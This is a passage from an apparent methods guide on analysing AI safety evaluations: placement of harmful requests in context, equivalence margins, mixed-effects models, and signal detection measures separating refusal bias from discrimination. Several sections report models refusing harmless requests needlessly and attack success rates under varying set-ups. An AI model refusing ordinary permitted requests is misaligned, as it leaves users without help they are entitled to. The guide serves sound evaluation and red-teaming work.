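A count of ranking reversals can mislead when models' scores are nearly equal. In Parupudi's study of 26 set-ups, one pair of neighbouring models differed by only three questions out of 3,679 in the reference set-up. The pair swapped order in 21 of the other set-ups, but the gap was too small for their original order to be meaningful.

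### Showing that an effect is small

B's 3-point difference isn't significant (*p* ≈ 0.20), but placement could still affect B, since the interval includes effects of up to 7.6 points. A small enough test will give a non-significant result for almost any model.

An equivalence test can support the claim that an effect is small. The evaluator first chooses a margin, which is the largest effect that wouldn't matter for the decision at hand. The usual method runs two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. This amounts to checking whether the whole 90% interval falls inside the margin. Here are four results with a margin of 5 points either way:

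| Invented result | Difference | 95% interval | 90% interval | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, 200 requests | 18 pp | 10.6 to 25.4 | 11.8 to 24.2 | Effect larger than the margin |
| Model B, 200 requests | 3 pp | −1.6 to 7.6 | −0.8 to 6.8 | Inconclusive |
| Model C, 800 requests | 1 pp | −1.3 to 3.3 | −0.9 to 2.9 | Equivalent |
| Model D, 2,000 requests | 3 pp | 1.6 to 4.4 | 1.8 to 4.2 | Real effect, but inside the margin |

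Model D shows why "significant" and "important" need separate tests. Placement clearly affects it, but by less than the evaluator had decided would matter.

The evaluator has to set the margin before seeing the results, because otherwise anyone could call B equivalent by widening the margin to 7 points. The margin should also suit the decision. A 5-point margin may be fine for checking that a product is safe enough, but it is too wide for ranking two models that are 3 points apart.

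Parupudi's study gives an example of a tie that doesn't prove equality. He compared neighbouring models using only the questions that both models answered consistently, whether right or wrong, in all 26 set-ups. Five of the 11 pairs gave identical results on those questions, and four more differed on a single question. But each comparison used only 72 to 336 of the 3,679 questions, and he says the models aren't provably equal. The interval he used could not have excluded zero for these nine pairs, because none had disagreements in both directions.

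### A model for more complicated designs

With two models and two placements, the calculations above are enough. A mixed-effects model becomes useful with more placements, several lengths or some missing runs. The basic version here is

log-odds of a safe response = β₀ + β₁ × B + β₂ × End + β₃ × B × End + *u*ᵢ

B is 1 for model B and 0 for model A, and End is 1 when the request is at the end. The last term, *u*ᵢ, describes how easy request *i* is to handle safely. The software assumes that these values follow a normal distribution around zero and estimates how widely they vary. Leaving *u*ᵢ out for the moment, the pooled rates give these values:

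| Term | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| β₀ | 0.71 | Model A at the start (67% safe) |
| β₁ | 0.62 | B's advantage over A at the start |
| β₂ | 1.03 | Effect on A of moving the request to the end |
| β₃ | −0.84 | How much smaller that effect is for B |

Adding all four coefficients, including the interaction β₃, gives log-odds of 1.52, which converts to B's 82% at the end position. A fit that includes *u*ᵢ would usually give somewhat larger effects, because pooling easy and hard requests without it shrinks the estimates.

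Reporting placement effects in log-odds rather than percentage points can change how models compare. Moving the request from the end to the start raises model A's unsafe rate from 15% to 33%, an increase of 18 percentage points that multiplies the odds of an unsafe response by 2.8. If the same move raises another model's rate from 2% to 5%, the increase is only 3 percentage points, but the odds are multiplied by 2.6. Placement therefore affects the two models almost equally on the log-odds scale. Percentage points are more useful for estimating how many extra harmful responses people will get, and odds are better for comparing models with very different baseline rates. The evaluator should choose the main scale in advance.

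The equation also assumes that placement shifts the log-odds by the same amount for every request. This is unlikely, and if the effect varies between requests, the interval for the placement effect can be too narrow. Evaluators can add a term that allows for this variation, but they need repeated runs to separate it from the model's randomness. The paired interval for model A already allows for both sources of variation.

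The main official case for mixed-effects models is in *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of guidance from NIST, the US standards agency. NIST tested 22 frontier AI models on three benchmarks and found that mixed-effects models often gave narrower intervals than simpler methods. They also need more assumptions, which NIST wants evaluators to state.

NIST also distinguishes accuracy on the exact questions in a benchmark from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions, and the same distinction applies to placement effects. The interval of 10.6 to 25.4 points treats the 200 requests as a sample from a larger set. For these exact 200 requests, the only uncertainty comes from the model's randomness. The estimated variance of a single outcome is half the rate at which outcomes changed between reruns, or 0.07 at the end and 0.09 at the start. The standard error is then √((0.07 + 0.09)/200)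 ≈ 2.8 points, and the interval is 12.5 to 23.5 points. The wider interval is usually the right one, because attackers won't limit themselves to the requests in the test.

Separating these two sources of variation can also help explain a score. In NIST's tests, models averaged about 83% on both a set of questions about small tables and a set of logic questions. Compared with the logic questions, their performance on the table questions was more consistent when a question was repeated but varied more from one question to another. In a placement test, if the failures at the start come from a few requests that nearly always fail, a safety team can study those requests. If any request might occasionally fail there, fixing a few won't help much.

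### More refusals or better judgement?

A higher refusal rate at one placement can mean that the model recognises harmful requests better there, or just that it refuses more of everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people pick out faint signals, provides a way to separate the two. It needs the refusal rates for both harmful and harmless requests:

*d*′ = *z*(harmful refused) − *z*(harmless refused)

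*c* = −½ × [*z*(harmful refused) + *z*(harmless refused)]

The function *z* converts a rate to a position on the normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A higher *d*′ means the model's refusals better separate harmful requests from harmless ones. A lower *c* means the model refuses more readily.

Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, applied this to system prompts. They gave 13 models the same requests under 72 system prompts, covering eight priorities (such as answering directly or refusing harmful requests) at three levels of detail. The most detailed prompts also told the model what to do when it was unsure.

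Changing the priority affected *c* much more than *d*′. Prompts that put refusal first gave an average *c* of 0.30, compared with 0.55 for prompts that put answering first, and *c* was lower with refusal first in all 13 models. More detail lowered *c* from 0.51 to 0.36, while *d*′ hardly changed (2.36 to 2.41). For a model with these averages, adding detail would raise refusals of harmful requests from 75% to 80% and refusals of harmless ones from 4.6% to 5.8%. An evaluator who tested only harmful requests would see the 5-point improvement in safety but not the increase in refusals of harmless requests.

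This is good evidence that refusal rates alone can mislead, but the study didn't move anything within the context, so it doesn't show that placement works the same way. It also has some weaknesses:

- GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro saw only 28 to 30 requests each, compared with 850 for the ten open models. Comparing all 13 models on the same 28 requests gave the same overall pattern, but only eight of those requests were unsafe.
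- The analysis counted anything other than a refusal as a failure to refuse, including a clarifying question or a safe alternative. A model that switched from flat refusals to safe alternatives would seem worse at recognising harm.
- An older 8-billion-parameter model labelled the responses. One person checked 105 responses from the three frontier models and agreed with 69% of the final labels.

The effect of detail on *d*′ wasn't significant (*p* = 0.14), which again doesn't show that detail had no effect. Gupta and Tanwisuth claim only that more detail didn't reliably improve *d*′.

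To apply the method to model A, suppose that all its safe responses were refusals and that the evaluator also ran 200 harmless requests at each placement. These are two possible results at the end:

| Invented results | Harmful refused | Harmless refused | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request at the start | 67% | 5% | 2.08 | 0.60 |
| Request at the end, if A refuses more of everything | 85% | 15% | 2.07 | 0.00 |
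| Request at the end, if A judges better | 85% | 5% | 2.68 | 0.30 |

The safety score is 85% in both cases. If A simply refuses more of everything, moving requests to the end would cause many needless refusals in ordinary use. For every 10 harmful requests and 1,000 harmless ones, it would prevent about two harmful responses and cause 100 needless refusals.

Because *c* averages the two rates after conversion, it falls in the last row even though A refuses no more harmless requests than before. Evaluators should therefore publish the refusal rates alongside *d*′ and *c*. They should also give an interval, since the rise in *d*′ from 2.08 to 2.68 has a margin of error of about 0.5 even with 200 requests of each kind.

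A lower *d*′ at the start wouldn't necessarily mean poor judgement, because the model may have lost track of the request. The benign twins described earlier can show whether this happened.

### What to publish

A reader should be able to check the analysis and repeat the test. For a placement test, that requires:

- **The exact contexts.** At least one complete input for each arm, and for agents the input to the call that the evaluator graded.
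- **The placement rule.** Where each element went, and whether the evaluator fixed the placement, drew it at random or searched for the worst one.
- **Results for each placement.** Ideally all four counts (safe at both, only one, only the other, neither), because the two rates alone don't give the paired interval.
- **The difference and its interval.** A claim that placement has no effect also needs the equivalence margin and the date when the evaluator set it.
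- **The rerun baseline.** How often outcomes changed when the placement stayed the same.
- **Refusals of harmless requests**, also by placement.
- **Any reversed ranking**, with the margin on each model's lead.

The main result for model A can be reported in a short paragraph: "Model A responded safely to 85% of 200 harmful requests when they were placed after the document and 67% when they were placed before it, a difference of 18 points (95% interval 10.6 to 25.4). It responded safely at both placements for 60% of requests, while two runs at the same placement were both safe for an average of 68%. The outcome changed for 32% of requests between placements and for 16% between identical runs."

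Published recommendations cover much but not all of this list. Ulurmak and Kurban come closest. They want evaluators to publish the exact template, the item order, the decoding settings, the number of prompt variants and the rule for combining results. That rule greatly affects model A's score, which is 76% if the evaluator averages the two placements, 67% if only the lower-scoring placement counts and 60% if a request has to be safe at both.

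Ulurmak and Kurban also distinguish repeating the same prompt from changing its wording, its order or the conversation history. Repetition shows whether a result is stable, and the changes show whether it depends on the set-up. A placement test needs both, so the rerun baseline belongs in the report. They suggest keeping separate records of the model's behaviour, the source of the data, and who ran the test and with what access. The rates by placement would go in the first record and the saved contexts in the second.

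Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, concentrate on noise and undocumented details. They ran one attack against Llama-3.1-8B in several reasonable set-ups, and its success rate ranged from 71% to 85% depending on the chat template, token filtering and the model's numerical precision. Without a system prompt, the rate was 47%. They recommend giving uncertainty intervals, reporting needless refusals alongside safety scores, and carefully documenting templates and judges. They make no recommendation about placement, although publishing the full template would reveal some of it.

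Beyer and colleagues also warn that a judge's false alarms inflate the measured success rates of attacks that make many attempts. Testing a request at several placements creates the same problem, as do LongSafety's two answers per case, and the problem grows with the number of placements. With ten placements and a 2% false alarm rate, a perfectly safe model would have at least one flagged response for about 18% of requests. Evaluators who count a request as unsafe after any single failure should therefore have people check the flagged responses.

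Parupudi recommends reporting a score as a range across set-ups, together with the share of questions the model gets right in all of them. He also recommends disclosing the full set-up, starting with the scoring method. On average, models kept 60% accuracy when an answer had to be right in every option order, but 31% when it had to be right under every scoring method. These results come from multiple-choice tests of models with up to 70 billion parameters, so they don't show that placement matters less than scoring in a long agent run.

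One of his recommendations, to compare models only on the items that both answer consistently, would be a mistake in a safety test. Model A answered 136 requests consistently, and 120 of those (88%) were answered safely. That is higher than its score at either placement, because the calculation drops all 50 requests that it answered unsafely only at the start placement, which are the ones an attacker would be most interested in.

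### Official guidance and system cards

In July 2026, government bodies from nine countries and the European Union published joint guidance on automated testing, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026). It tells evaluators to keep full logs of what the model read and wrote, record the prompt templates, run several trials per item and report uncertainty. Evaluators who followed it would keep the information needed to work out the placements.

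However, the document does not mention placement or the order of items or answer options. This is partly because it mostly covers capability tests and leaves out refusal tests, agent tests and tests of how a model tends to behave. But it does cover multiple-choice tests, and there is strong evidence that option order affects them. That evidence would easily have justified recommending that evaluators vary the order.

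NIST released a draft guide to automated benchmark tests in January 2026, with a section on analysing and reporting results. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST's announcement of the draft, mentions neither order nor placement. It only outlines the draft, though, so the guide itself may still discuss them.

The comparisons described earlier, from OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1, show the effect of adding instructions, but they don't give separate rates for the same instruction or request at different placements. The main results tables for four recent Chinese models don't report these rates either.

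A buyer who needs a separate rate for each placement can ask the developer for the saved contexts and the result of each run. These records are enough to calculate the rates if the test varied the placement; otherwise, the buyer will need new runs.
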